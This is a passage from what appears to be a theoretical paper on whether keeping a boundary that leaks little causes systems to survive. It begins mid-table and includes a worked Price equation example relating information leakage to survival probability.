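| A measure over possible partitions | Infiltration and exfiltration, and Beck and Ramstead's labels that move | A way to exclude empty patches and compare candidates fairly |
| A selection process | Persistence, reproduction, and models such as Adler's | A process that follows from the world's own rules |
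| A conclusion stronger than persistence | Mathematical and experimental results on modules | Evidence that keeping a boundary causes systems to survive or spread |

The second and third requirements are hard to satisfy together. To say that a kind of system has become more common, we have to count examples of it, so we need to know where each one begins and ends. Hermida and Okasha describe a similar problem with the proposal that selection acts on the chemical cycles that pass through living things, which is that it is hard to tell whether two cycles are competing variants or parts of one larger process. A theorem about boundaries could avoid circularity if it identified candidates by the same measure at every time, whether or not they survive, and then showed which ones last.

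A standard result from evolutionary theory, the Price equation, shows what the theorem would have to prove. Let $s$ be a system's chance of surviving one step and $L$ its leakage. If nothing reproduces and no system's leakage changes, the average leakage is expected to change by

$$\Delta\langle L\rangle = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,L)}{\langle s\rangle}.$$

Suppose half of the systems leak 0.05 bits and survive with probability 0.99, and the other half leak 0.50 bits and survive with probability 0.90. The covariance between leakage and survival probability is −0.0101. Dividing it by the average survival probability, 0.945, gives a fall in average leakage of 0.0107 bits, from 0.275 to 0.264.

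The equation is true by definition, so it doesn't determine whether the covariance is negative. Proving the theorem would require deriving a negative covariance from the rules of the world, and the paramecia suggest that the covariance will not be negative everywhere. It would also require showing that lower leakage *causes* survival, since hardness could produce the same covariance among rocks. One could test this in a simulation by making a boundary leak more, leaving the rest of the system unchanged, and seeing whether the system survives for less time.
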